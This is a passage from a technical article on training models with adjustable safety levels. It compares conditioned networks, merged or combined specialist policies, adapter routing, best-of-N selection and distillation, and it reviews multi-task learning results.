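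$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\lambda \sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\ \mathcal{L}\big(y,\ f(x, \theta, \lambda),\ \lambda\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $\theta$ its parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, and $(x, y)$ an example with its correct answer. If $\lambda$ were not an input to $f$, the network could learn only one compromise for all settings of $\lambda$.

The distribution $P$ determines how much training each setting gets, and so controls the coverage loss described in the previous section. A setting that $P$ draws 2% of the time supplies 2% of the examples, and training may leave a sizeable loss at that setting if doing so slightly improves the others.

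The method in a later paper with the same main title, *You Only Train Once* (2025), learns the loss weights as parameters along with the network. The developer doesn't have to search for good weights, but the user can't adjust them.

### How the level enters the network

The simplest way to give a model a safety level is to append it to the input. In the first layer, this adds a fixed multiple of the level to each unit's input, so the level can shift a unit's activity but can't directly change how strongly the unit responds to the rest of the input. Later layers have to learn any more complicated effects.

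Feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM, gives the level more direct control. A small side network takes the level and produces two numbers for each feature, a scale and a shift:

$$\tilde h_c = \gamma_c(\lambda)\, h_c + \beta_c(\lambda)$$

Here $h_c$ is the value of feature $c$ and $\tilde h_c$ is the value passed on to the next layer. Suppose a driving policy has a feature for how close a pedestrian is, and brakes when this feature exceeds 1. If the feature is 0.6, the car drives on at the permissive level, where the scale is 1, and brakes at the strict level, where a scale of 2 raises the feature to 1.2. The perception that produced the 0.6 is the same at both levels. A scale of zero switches a feature off.

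This control requires few extra parameters. Lieberman and colleagues add about 8,400 with a single FiLM block near the end of an image classifier. In linear variational autoencoders, gating each unit according to the setting can exactly reproduce the best parameters for every setting, so a small amount of conditioning sometimes eliminates the capacity gap.

A hypernetwork goes further and generates the main network's weights from the level. In the extreme case, every level gets its own network and only the generator is shared. This makes the generator much larger. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so a generator with 100 hidden units needs 100 million parameters in its last layer to produce them. A FiLM generator of the same width needs 200,000 in its last layer to produce 1,000 scales and 1,000 shifts.

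### Early results in image generation and compression

Dosovitskiy and Djolonga tried their method on three tasks: image compression, style transfer (redrawing a photograph in the style of a painting), and training variational autoencoders with an adjustable balance between accurate reconstruction and compact codes. In style transfer, the network took five loss weights as input and reproduced the results of separately trained networks. The conditioned autoencoders also came very close to matching those trained at one weight, but they needed larger networks.

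The drawback of conditioning was clearest in compression, where the conditioned network approached the quality of the single-weight networks only when its capacity was a third larger. Lieberman and colleagues describe the outcome as a small performance penalty in exchange for efficiency. The theory of the amortization gap predicts such a penalty for a network of limited size. Still, one network that is a third larger has far fewer parameters than even two separate networks combined.

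Later compression models narrowed the difference. Iwai (2024), in *Controlling Rate Distortion and Realism*, presents a single model with adjustable file size, accuracy and realism that matches or outperforms leading models built for one file size. The model also uses a new training loss, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, and a specialist trained with the same loss might be better still.

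### Adjustable robustness

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, applied the idea to a trade-off that is closer to safety. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly to make a classifier fail. Training on such images makes a classifier more robust, but usually less accurate on ordinary ones. Developers set the balance with a weight $\lambda$:

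$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attacked}}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the network learns only from attacked images, and *Sparse Mixture Once-for-all Adversarial Training* (2023) notes that this significantly reduces its accuracy on clean ones. Developers normally fix $\lambda$ before training. Wang and colleagues instead draw it at random for each image, feed it to FiLM blocks throughout the network, and let the user choose it after training.

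Their first version performed much worse than networks trained for one weight. On photographs of house numbers (SVHN), its accuracy under attack stayed between 61.8% and 62.6% as $\lambda$ went from 0.1 to 1, and its accuracy on clean images stayed below 94%. The span was close to zero because the network had learned to handle attacked images and made little use of its $\lambda$ input.

They traced the failure to batch normalization, a standard component that rescales each feature using its mean and variance. In separately trained networks, these statistics largely overlapped for all values of $\lambda$ above zero but changed sharply between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, so a single set could not work for both. They gave the network two sets of normalization layers, one for $\lambda = 0$ and one for all values above zero, and kept the remaining layers shared.

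With this change, one network could be adjusted from 94.4% clean accuracy and 62.2% accuracy under attack to 97.1% and 37.3%. On all three datasets, its trade-offs nearly matched those of the separately trained networks and were sometimes better. The same held under three other attack methods.

The original network also worked when training left out $\lambda = 0$. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, it came within half a percentage point of the separately trained networks at the remaining weights. But its best clean accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 93.1% for the version with two sets of normalization layers. So most of the settings were similar enough to share every layer, but $\lambda = 0$ needed its own normalization layers. A developer can't assume that safety levels are similar just because their numbers are close.

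Wang and colleagues also tested how the choice of training weights affects the results. Their default set was 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1. Adding 0.6 and 0.8 made almost no difference. Drawing $\lambda$ from the whole range changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points on house numbers but took 10% more passes through the data. At six values that neither set contained, such as 0.15 and 0.7, the adjustable network matched or beat networks trained specially for those values. This is good evidence that learning transfers between settings, at least within the training range.

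How they encoded the weight $\lambda$ mattered more. The best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.5% when $\lambda$ was a plain number and 93.7% when each value of $\lambda$ had its own random 128-dimensional vector, orthogonal to the others.

The adjustable network matched the specialists with a sixth of the training at each weight. Wang and colleagues trained all the house-number networks for 80 passes through the data. Each specialist used all 80 passes for one weight, while the adjustable network divided them among six, or about 13 passes each. Most of what it learned at one weight must therefore have carried over to the others.

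Reducing the network's capacity did not obviously hurt the result either. In an extended version, the user could also choose to run only three quarters or half of the channels in each layer. At each width, the trade-offs stayed very close to those of networks with a fixed weight. At three-quarters width, the most robust setting was 0.7 points better than theirs on clean images and 1.3 points better under attack. The fixed-weight networks also had to work at all three widths, so they were not full specialists.

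### When the conditioned model does better

Lieberman and colleagues found cases where conditioning improved performance. They studied classifiers for problems with few positive examples, such as detecting melanoma when most images show harmless skin lesions. Some loss functions help with this imbalance by changing how much the rare class counts. The best setting depends on how many missed cancers a clinic will accept to avoid false alarms, so the setting is similar to a safety level.

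For each loss function, they trained 16 ordinary classifiers with different fixed settings and 16 conditioned ones with different distributions of settings. The table gives the best score from each group. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion. Every training set had about 41,000 images of harmless lesions.

| Melanoma images in training | Focal loss: fixed | Focal loss: conditioned | Vector-scaling loss: fixed | Vector-scaling loss: conditioned |
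|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,105 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| 410 | 0.905 | 0.910 | 0.905 | 0.914 |
| 205 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 0.884 | 0.911 |

Conditioning made no difference when melanomas were fairly common in the data, but the benefit grew as they became rarer. Part of the benefit could come from selection, because each conditioned classifier with the vector-scaling loss could run at 20 settings. The best conditioned score is therefore the highest of 320 combinations, compared with 16 for the fixed classifiers. Selection can't explain the whole difference in the data with 205 melanomas, because most of the conditioned classifiers there beat the best fixed one.

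Varying the setting during training helped only when the network received that setting as input, so extra randomness does not explain the result either. On a task of telling cars from trucks, the score with the vector-scaling loss was 0.918 for fixed settings and 0.930 with conditioning. When the setting varied in the loss but was not fed to the network, the score fell to 0.886.

But we can learn little from the result about whether a setting produces the behaviour it is supposed to. The conditioned melanoma classifier that performed best was trained with one of its two settings between 0.1 and 0.3, but it scored highest when that setting was 0, outside the training range. Its developers chose the input that worked best after training, whereas a user of a safety control expects each setting to produce the behaviour on its label.

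Conditioning also failed badly when combined with an optimizer that looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss. The score with 410 melanomas dropped from 0.895 to 0.650, although the same combination gave better scores on the car and truck task. The benefit of sharing therefore depends on the training procedure as well as on how related the settings are.

### Are the specialists just short of data?

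The melanoma results support the objection that sharing helps only because each specialist has too little data or computing power. With enough of both, a specialist could learn good features by itself, and sharing would no longer help.

This is right in the limit of unlimited data. In Maurer and colleagues' bound, the advantage of sharing shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the earlier table, the bound for ten settings was 10.8 units lower with shared features than with separate training. With a hundred times as much data, the difference would be 1.1 units, and any loss from limited capacity would remain.

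But the shared-model view only requires a conditioned policy to match the specialists, which it can do if it loses nothing by sharing. Beating them would require exploiting some weakness in their training. Wang and colleagues trained each specialist on the full dataset, for as many passes as the adjustable network, and the adjustable network was still about as good. More images might have improved the specialists, so they may have been short of data even with the whole dataset.

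A policy trained at a strict safety level also gets few chances to learn how hazards develop, because it rarely encounters them once it has learned to stay far away. A conditioned policy encounters hazards while training at permissive levels and can use what it learns at strict ones. A strict specialist could make up for this with more episodes, but most would be uneventful. The conditioned policy's advantage would be smaller where developers can train every specialist on the same recorded data, including encounters with hazards.

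However, the scarcity of positive examples does not reliably predict the size of the gain. On a dataset of eye scans with only seven positive training examples, Lieberman and colleagues found that conditioning raised the score from 0.980 to 0.984 with the vector-scaling loss. This was a smaller gain than on the melanoma dataset, which had 205 positive examples. The eye-scan scores were already high, which left little room for improvement.

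Experiments on language models show that when sharing hurts, the cause is hard to identify. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) measures the value of training a model on two skills together at a matched budget. Its experiments vary the rank of a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights whose rank determines how much fine-tuning can change the model. The value of joint training changed sign as the rank varied, which is what we would expect if capacity were the problem. But in a simple linear model with no capacity limit, spreading the budget over two skills was enough to make the value negative. The paper therefore rates the evidence for the capacity explanation as mixed.

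Larger models did not reliably benefit more from joint training either. *The Free-Recipe Limit* compares two model families, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and finds that neither the number of parameters nor the skill of the fine-tuned model predicted whether joint training would help. Two models of 14 billion parameters gave opposite results. Two different skills have less in common than two safety levels, so interference should be a smaller problem for a conditioned policy. But a developer would still have to measure the gap on the model in question rather than infer it from the model's size.

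## Why a few trained policies may be enough: merging, routing and distilling

A developer can also train a few specialist policies, such as one rewarded only for helpfulness and one only for harmlessness, and combine them to get the safety levels in between. The methods differ in what the developer has to store and how much computation each answer takes.

| Method | What the developer stores | Computation for each answer |
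|---|---|---|
| Averaging parameters | one model per goal | one model |
| Combining predictions | one model per goal, all in memory | every model |
| Routing between adapters | one base model, small adapters and a router | one model and its active adapters |
| Selecting among answers | one model and two scoring models | many answers, with scores for each |
| Distilling | one final model | one model |

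### Averaging parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on each of $N$ rewards, which gives $N$ sets of parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$. The merged policy uses a weighted average of them:

$$\theta_\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^N \lambda_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

With two specialists, moving $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 produces a continuous range of policies without further training.

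Averaging the parameters of two specialists may not produce intermediate behaviour, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Suppose a model multiplies its input by $qk$, the product of its two parameters, and the ideal product is 1 at the strict level and 4 at the permissive level. A strict specialist at $(1, 1)$ and a permissive one at $(-2, -2)$ both have the ideal product. But their average is $(-0.5, -0.5)$, with a product of 0.25, which is wrong for both levels and every level between them. If the permissive specialist had instead learned $(2, 2)$, which gives exactly the same behaviour as $(-2, -2)$, the average would be $(1.5, 1.5)$, with a product of 2.25, close to the halfway value of 2.5.

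Language models have the same ambiguity. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that attention layers multiply two matrices, so reversing the sign of both leaves a model's behaviour unchanged but can ruin an average of its weights with another model's.

A common starting point helps prevent this. In the example, if both specialists start at $(1.2, 1.2)$ and follow the gradient, they end at $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$. Small parameter changes during fine-tuning also help. For a small change $\delta$ from the starting point $\theta_0$, the output is approximately $f(\theta_0) + \nabla f(\theta_0)\cdot\delta$, which is linear in $\delta$, so averaging the parameters nearly averages the outputs. Networks trained from scratch generally can't be merged this way.

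Rame and colleagues state the condition they need in terms of rewards. For every reward $R_k$,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \ge \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

The right-hand side is also the expected score from picking specialist $i$ with probability $\lambda_i$ before each episode, so the condition guarantees only that merging is at least as good as random switching. A policy trained for the intermediate level could still be better than both.

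Rame and colleagues found that merging two trained models worked nearly as well as training a separate model for each weighting. They measured the area between the achieved trade-offs and an ideal point, so lower is better. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, merging scored 0.367 on news summaries, against 0.340 for separate training, and 1.176 on summaries of Reddit posts, against 1.186. On image captions, both scored 0.140.

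Their test closest to an adjustable safety level used a simulated humanoid, with a reward equal to its speed minus $\alpha$ times the squared size of its actions. One specialist was risky, trained with $\alpha = 0$, and the other was cautious, trained with $\alpha = 1$. Merging them gave better trade-offs than randomly switching between them would, but a policy trained at $\alpha = 0.5$ did slightly better than the merged ones.

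In image generation, merging did better than training on the combined reward. Giving 10% or 20% of the weight to the second specialist even raised the score on the first specialist's own reward. The first specialist therefore can't have been optimal, which is again why the measured gap is negative.

### Choosing different endpoints

Policies trained on single goals aren't necessarily the best ones to average. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, illustrate this with two rewards that depend on two parameters:

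$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2$$

The specialists' solutions are $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, which average to $(2, 0)$. But the best solution for equal weights is $(2, -0.6)$, because the second reward is four times as sensitive to $y$ as the first. The average therefore scores 0.9 points lower in combined reward than the best solution, even though both rewards are simple and nothing is wrong with the signs.

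To solve this, they train both endpoints on mixtures of the rewards, for example with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for one policy and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other. They then choose the merging coefficients so that the training weights combine to the user's weights. For a user who cares only about the first reward, the coefficients are 3 and −2, so the merged policy lies far outside the range between the two trained ones. The table shows how much reward each approach loses in the example, compared with the best solution for each user.

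| Policies averaged | Loss at equal weights | Loss if only $r_1$ matters |
|---|---|---|
| Single-goal specialists, equal coefficients at equal weights | 0.90 | 0 |
| Single-goal specialists, best coefficients | 0.26 | 0 |
| Policies trained at 0.8/0.2 and 0.2/0.8 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Policies trained at 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6 | 0.0006 | 0.87 |

Moving the endpoints inwards almost eliminates the loss in the middle but creates a large one at the end. This would be a poor choice for a developer who most needs the strictest level to be right. Tuning the coefficients of ordinary specialists removes most of the loss in the middle without harming either end.

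In experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, Bone Soups, a merging method from Xie and colleagues, got a hypervolume of 1.24 for helpfulness against harmlessness, compared with 1.06 for merging single-goal specialists. Rewards-in-Context, a conditioned model that reads the desired scores in its prompt, got only 0.45. But on a trade-off between two measures of summary quality, Rewards-in-Context scored highest, with 1.23 against 1.12 for Bone Soups. Rewards-in-Context learns from labelled examples, while the merged models are trained with reinforcement learning, so these results don't isolate the effect of conditioning.

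### Merging repeatedly during training

Specialists that drift too far apart merge badly. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, limit the drift by merging every $m$ steps and restarting all the specialists from the merged model. If they merge after every step, the result is

$$\sum_i w_i(\theta - \eta\, g_i) = \theta - \eta \sum_i w_i\, g_i$$

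where $g_i$ is the gradient for goal $i$, $w_i$ its weight and $\eta$ the step size. This is ordinary training on the combined loss. Merging only once, at the end, gives rewarded soups. Repeated merging covers everything in between.

They tested it on three tasks, each with three equally weighted goals. The table shows average scores, where higher is better.

| Method | Small molecules | DNA sequences | Reddit summaries |
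|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a combined reward | 1.291 | 0.567 | 0.453 |
| Merging once | 1.306 | 0.567 | 0.473 |
| Merging repeatedly | 1.402 | 0.593 | 0.485 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.677 | 0.584 | 0.452 |

Repeated merging had the best average on every task, but it didn't improve all goals equally. On molecules, its scores were less balanced across goals than those of any other method.

The method has a more serious drawback for an adjustable safety level. Every merge uses the weights, so the developer has to choose them before training, and a different weighting would need a new run. A developer could keep the last set of specialists and merge them in other proportions, but Ghari and colleagues tested only equal weights, so their results don't show how well that would work.

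### Combining predictions

Averaging the specialists' predictions instead of their parameters avoids the problem with signs. Shi and colleagues derive the correct way to do it from the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With that penalty, the best policy for reward $R_i$ has a known form:

$$\pi_i(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R_i(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Raising each specialist's probability to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives

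$$\prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\sum_i w_i R_i(x,y)/\beta}$$

because the weights sum to one. This is exactly the best policy for the weighted reward, so optimal specialists would make training at intermediate weights unnecessary.

A program can't compare all possible responses, so it applies the rule one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks the token with the highest product. Suppose a permissive specialist gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B 0.2, while a strict one gives them 0.02 and 0.6. The ordinary average is slightly higher for A, at 0.41 against 0.40 for B. With equal weights, the product rule gives B 0.35 and A only 0.13, so a very low probability from one specialist can nearly rule out a token.

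Choosing token by token only approximates the best full response, and every specialist has to process every token. The specialists can differ in size and architecture as long as they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models, and with one weighting the combination scored better on coding than any of the three alone.

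With helpfulness, harmlessness and humour weighted equally, combining predictions gave an overall reward 12.8% higher than merging parameters. Combining predictions did worse than separately trained models at balancing harmlessness and humour. Xie and colleagues found much smaller differences from merging, with a hypervolume of 1.08 against 1.06 for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 1.09 against 1.12 for helpfulness and humour.

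The weights can also be negative. With weights of 5 on a helpfulness specialist and −4 on a safety specialist, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, and the model gave encouraging answers to a question about arson. A developer who offers this kind of control therefore has to restrict the weights users can set.

### When the endpoints miss the middle

The objection to all these methods is that the best policy for an intermediate level may do something that neither specialist does. Shi and colleagues give an example with four possible answers:

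| Answer | Score on goal 1 | Score on goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty for drifting, one specialist always answers A and the other always answers B. The best answer for equal weights is C, but neither specialist's behavior would change if C and D swapped scores. No method that uses only these two policies can therefore determine whether C or D is better.

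The penalty solves this in principle, because each specialist keeps some probability on every answer and gives more to C than to D. If the starting model gives equal probability to all four answers and $\beta = 0.05$, each specialist is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more likely to give its top answer than C. The product rule then correctly ranks C first only if those tiny probabilities are accurate. Shi and colleagues' bound on the loss grows with the largest error in any specialist's log-probabilities, including those for answers it almost never gives.

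They also prove that, even with the penalty, the best policy for a given weighting is sometimes not any average of the specialists' parameters. A third specialist near the middle would help, but it would require another training run.

### Routing between adapters

Low-rank adapters reduce the cost of storing specialists. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, specialist $i$ is a correction $B_iA_i$, the product of two thin matrices. A router, which is a small network, decides how much of each correction to use for an input $h$ at safety level $s$:

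$$h' = Wh + \sum_i g_i(h, s)\,B_iA_i h$$

A layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 16 adds 131,072, or 0.8%. Five specialists would therefore add 4%, plus the router's weights.

A hierarchical router can first use the requested level to select a few relevant adapters, then use the text to decide how to mix them. At the same setting, it could use the strict adapter for a question about explosives and a more permissive one for a question about cooking. If the router ignores the text, the formula reduces to a weighted average of the corrections. Averaging the products $B_iA_i$, instead of the $B$ and $A$ matrices separately, avoids the sign problem in the $qk$ example.

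Routing is more flexible than a fixed average because it reads the text, but it makes safety depend on the router. If the router mistakes a dangerous request for a harmless one, the strict adapter's training doesn't help.

### Selecting answers from one frozen model

A developer can even avoid training specialists altogether. Best-of-$N$ selection samples several answers from one model and returns the one with the highest score. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, adapt this to a cost limit with a method they call LARA. One scoring model estimates an answer's helpfulness $r$, another estimates its harm $c$, and the system picks the answer with the highest

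$$r_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)$$

This uses the multiplier $\lambda$ from the Lagrangian described earlier, and LARA computes its value from the limit. With the penalty for drifting, the best policy's expected cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a program can find the smallest $\lambda$ that meets the limit by halving the search range at each step. Chittepu and colleagues did this with 2,000 prompts and 20 answers to each. To be cautious, they repeated the estimate on resampled data and used a value near the top of the results.

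The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model that picked the best of 20 answers. The costs come from the scoring model, and a more negative cost means less harm.

| Cost limit | $\lambda$ | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | not achievable |

The method met every limit except the strictest, and a new limit requires only a new value of $\lambda$. But the range of limits covers only about one unit of cost, and near its strict end, lowering the limit by 0.25 raised $\lambda$ tenfold.

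Selection can only use answers that the model already gives. If the model produces a safe and useful answer to some prompt 1% of the time, 20 samples contain at least one such answer only 18% of the time. A specialist could learn to give such an answer every time. This may partly explain why Safe RLHF, which fine-tunes the model under a limit on harmfulness, had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness in Chittepu and colleagues' comparison.

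It's also unclear how much harm the adjustment prevents. Changing $\lambda$ made little difference to GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the answers' helpfulness or harmlessness. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini doesn't separate the two qualities, since its ratings of them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialized scoring models. That explains how its ratings could miss a real change, but it would take human ratings to show that there was one.

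### Distilling specialists into one model

Distillation trains a student model to imitate one or more specialist teachers. The developer can then discard the teachers and serve only the student, so each answer takes the usual amount of compute.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this approach for a large general-purpose model. Willison's blog post *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the model was trained on reasoning, agent and alignment data "distilled from specialists", then went through thousands of steps of further reinforcement learning. The final model's performance reflects both stages, so it doesn't show how much the student lost in distillation or how much the later training recovered.

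DeepSeek-AI also released a variant trained only on reasoning data. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the general model performed about as well as GPT-5, while the variant surpassed GPT-5. The variant also used more computing power, so its advantage may not come from specialization alone.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) provides a more direct measurement by combining specialists in mathematical reasoning. Their goals are strictly ranked, with correct answers first and short answers last, much as Yao and colleagues compare policies on safety before reward.

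The student writes an answer, and the training program checks it against each goal in order. The specialist for the first goal that the answer fails becomes the teacher, and provides the probabilities it would have given to each next token for the student to learn from. If the answer passes every check, the student keeps its current behaviour. For example, the correctness specialist teaches the student when an answer is both wrong and too long, and the brevity specialist does so only when the answer is already correct.

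A lesson in brevity could still make the student less accurate. Let $d$ be the change that the teacher recommends in the token log-probabilities, and $\Delta$ the change that a higher-priority specialist would make. If the two conflict, meaning that $\langle d, \Delta\rangle < 0$, the program removes the conflicting part:

$$d \leftarrow d - \frac{\langle d, \Delta\rangle}{\|\Delta\|^2}\,\Delta$$

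Jang and colleagues report how much of each specialist's improvement the student keeps:

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{base model}}{\text{best specialist} - \text{base model}}$$

The measured gap is zero at 100% and negative above that. The table compares distillation with averaging the specialists' parameters, in a model with about 30 billion parameters.

| Method | Accuracy, two specialists | Brevity, two specialists | Accuracy, four specialists | Brevity, four specialists |
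|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 102.9% | 46.9% | 90.6% | 28.0% |
| Equal average | 61.2% | 67.2% | 31.4% | 40.2% |
| Average favouring correctness | 72.7% | 44.4% | 30.5% | 28.5% |

The accuracy figures have standard errors of about 12 to 16 points, so the advantage over averaging is uncertain with two specialists but fairly clear with four. With four, the student solved 74.8% of the problems and the best specialist 75.2%, a small gap in absolute terms.

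In exchange, the student with four specialists became slightly worse than the base model at the lower-priority goals of checking its work and reasoning efficiently. Strict priorities can leave the later teachers with few answers to correct. That tradeoff is acceptable if accuracy matters more than everything below it, but a chatbot that gave harmlessness the same absolute priority could lose most of the helpfulness its specialists had learned.

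When Jang and colleagues assigned teachers at random, the four-specialist student was less accurate than the base model, so the benefit came from matching the teacher to the fault. Also removing conflicts raised the retained accuracy gain from 54.0% to 90.6%. However, each four-specialist result comes from a single training run. Three runs with two specialists gave average retained gains between 81% and 95%.

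Distillation alone doesn't produce an adjustable model. This student has one fixed order of priorities, and changing it would require more training. To keep the model adjustable, a developer could give the student the safety level as an input and have the specialist for that level teach it. The result would be a conditioned policy, with the same limits on capacity and coverage as any other conditioned policy.

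### Adding more goals

Training one specialist per goal means training far fewer models than training one for every combination of weights. If users can set weights in steps of 0.1, two goals have 11 combinations and five goals have 1,001. Merging needs two specialists in the first case and five in the second. A conditioned policy is a single model in either case, but it has to learn to respond to all the combinations.

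But the specialists also become harder to combine as their number grows. An equal average gives each specialist's changes half the weight when there are two and a quarter when there are four, so performance on each goal depends more on whether the other specialists' changes also improve it. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, equal averaging retained 61% of the accuracy gain with two specialists and 31% with four, although the specialists themselves also changed. Rame and colleagues had better results with five captioning models, whose equal average beat the starting model on four of five quality measures. All five measures reward similarity to the same human captions, so they leave much less room for conflict than helpfulness and harmlessness do.

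## Whether training on several tasks at once helps or hurts each one

Researchers studying multi-task learning, where one model trains on several tasks at once, have found both interference between tasks, which favors specialists, and transfer between them, which favors a shared model. The tasks they study are often as different as separate video games or languages, so the results do not carry over directly to safety levels. But the results show what causes each effect and how it changes with model size.

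### Conflicting gradients

Training lowers a loss by moving the parameters a short way against its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. When a model learns two tasks, the usual step adds their gradients, $g_1$ and $g_2$. With step size $\eta$, the first task's loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_1 \approx -\eta\,\big(\|g_1\|^2 + g_1\cdot g_2\big)$$

The first term always lowers the loss. The second raises it when the gradients conflict, meaning that $g_1\cdot g_2 < 0$.

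Suppose two tasks have loss gradients $g_1 = (3, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$, and the learning rate is $\eta = 0.1$. The gradients add up to $(2, 1)$, so a step on both tasks moves the parameters by $(-0.2, -0.1)$. The first loss falls by 0.6, but the second rises by 0.1. A step on the second task alone would have lowered its loss by 0.2.

The second task's loss rises here because its gradient is less than half as long as the first task's. If the two gradients had the same length, updating the model with their sum could not raise either loss under this approximation, however much their directions conflicted.

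Gradient surgery changes the gradients before adding them. *T3S* (2026) describes the best-known method, PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each gradient, as Jang and colleagues did in distillation. In the example, the gradients become $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(0, 1)$, and an update with the same step size lowers the first loss by 0.45 and the second by 0.10.

Gradient surgery methods such as PCGrad can't remove a real trade-off between tasks. When no step can improve one task without hurting the other, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so PCGrad reduces both to zero. Frequent conflicts late in training may therefore only mean that the model has reached the Pareto front.

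### Competition for capacity

A model can also be too small for its tasks, however well the training goes. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) gives an example with three linear prediction tasks, three data points and a shared network with one hidden unit. The correct predictions for the three tasks are approximately

$$(0.98,\ 0,\ 0.2), \qquad (-0.49,\ -0.85,\ 0.2), \qquad (-0.49,\ 0.85,\ 0.2)$$

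With one hidden unit, the network's predictions for all three tasks must be multiples of a single vector. If the network fits the first task perfectly, about 81% of the squared error remains on each of the other two. Gradient surgery wouldn't help, but two more hidden units would let the network fit all three tasks exactly.

Experiments rarely separate the two causes, because a larger network tends to reduce both. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) found in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* that gradient conflicts were less frequent in networks with more parameters.

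### Reinforcement learning on many tasks

Nauman and colleagues compared a shared agent with specialists on simulated robots and 26 Atari games. Their method, BRC, uses a very large network to predict future reward, and a loss that keeps tasks with large rewards from producing much stronger gradients than the rest. The agent also receives a learned vector that identifies the task, so its policy is conditioned on the task in the same way that a steerable model's policy is conditioned on a safety level.

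On the robot benchmarks, the shared agent performed as well as or better than the BRC specialists. On 20 difficult humanoid tasks, it matched the best specialists with half as many steps of experience per task and one-fortieth as many parameter updates. This depended on the method, because a standard algorithm performed worse when trained on many tasks at once than on each one separately.

The shared agent had the same size and settings as each specialist and the same number of steps per task. With 20 tasks, it therefore saw 20 times as much data as any one specialist and as much as all 20 combined, but it used a twentieth of their total parameters and updates. Sharing was clearly better when total data was matched. Giving each specialist 20 times the data might have changed the result. Making the specialists larger probably would not have, since they stopped improving at about 64 million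 parameters, while the shared agent kept improving beyond 250 million.

On Atari, with scores scaled so that random play is 0% and a human is 100%, the shared agent averaged 84.9% and the specialists 66.7%. But Boxing alone accounts for about four fifths of the difference. In that game, the shared agent scored 45.1 points and the specialist −0.1, compared with 12.1 for a human. The specialists did better in 14 of 25 games, leaving out Ms. Pac-Man, where the specialist's published score looks like a copying error.

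Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-World Models*, tested a different design on the same 26 games. Their agent practises in a simulation produced by a world model, which learns to predict what happens next. The shared agent scored 110.4%, and 26 specialists trained with a related method, STORM, scored 114.2%. The STORM specialists also scored well above BRC's shared agent, so a shared agent that beats specialists trained by its own method may still score below the best specialists available.

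A third project, the Newt world model by Hansen and colleagues, covers 200 tasks, including walking, handling objects and playing arcade games. Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Newt against other multi-task agents in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

| Shared agent | Size compared with specialists | Data compared with specialists | Result |
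|---|---|---|---|
| BRC | equal to one specialist | equal per task | as good or better on robots, higher average on Atari |
| Mixture-of-World Models | about 13 times one specialist, half of all 26 combined | equal per game | 3.8 points lower |
| Newt | no specialists in the comparison | no specialists in the comparison | no measured gap |

Obando-Ceron and colleagues' results show that the number of parameters is a poor measure of usable capacity, but they do not show whether sharing a network hurt any task. Their agent, MR.Q, does not plan ahead, but it learns features by predicting the next state and reward. It learned faster than Newt on the 200 tasks, although the final scores were similar. On one set of 12 robot tasks, 89 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in its features. Without the part of the network that learns by prediction, that number fell to 21, and many units in the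 network became inactive.

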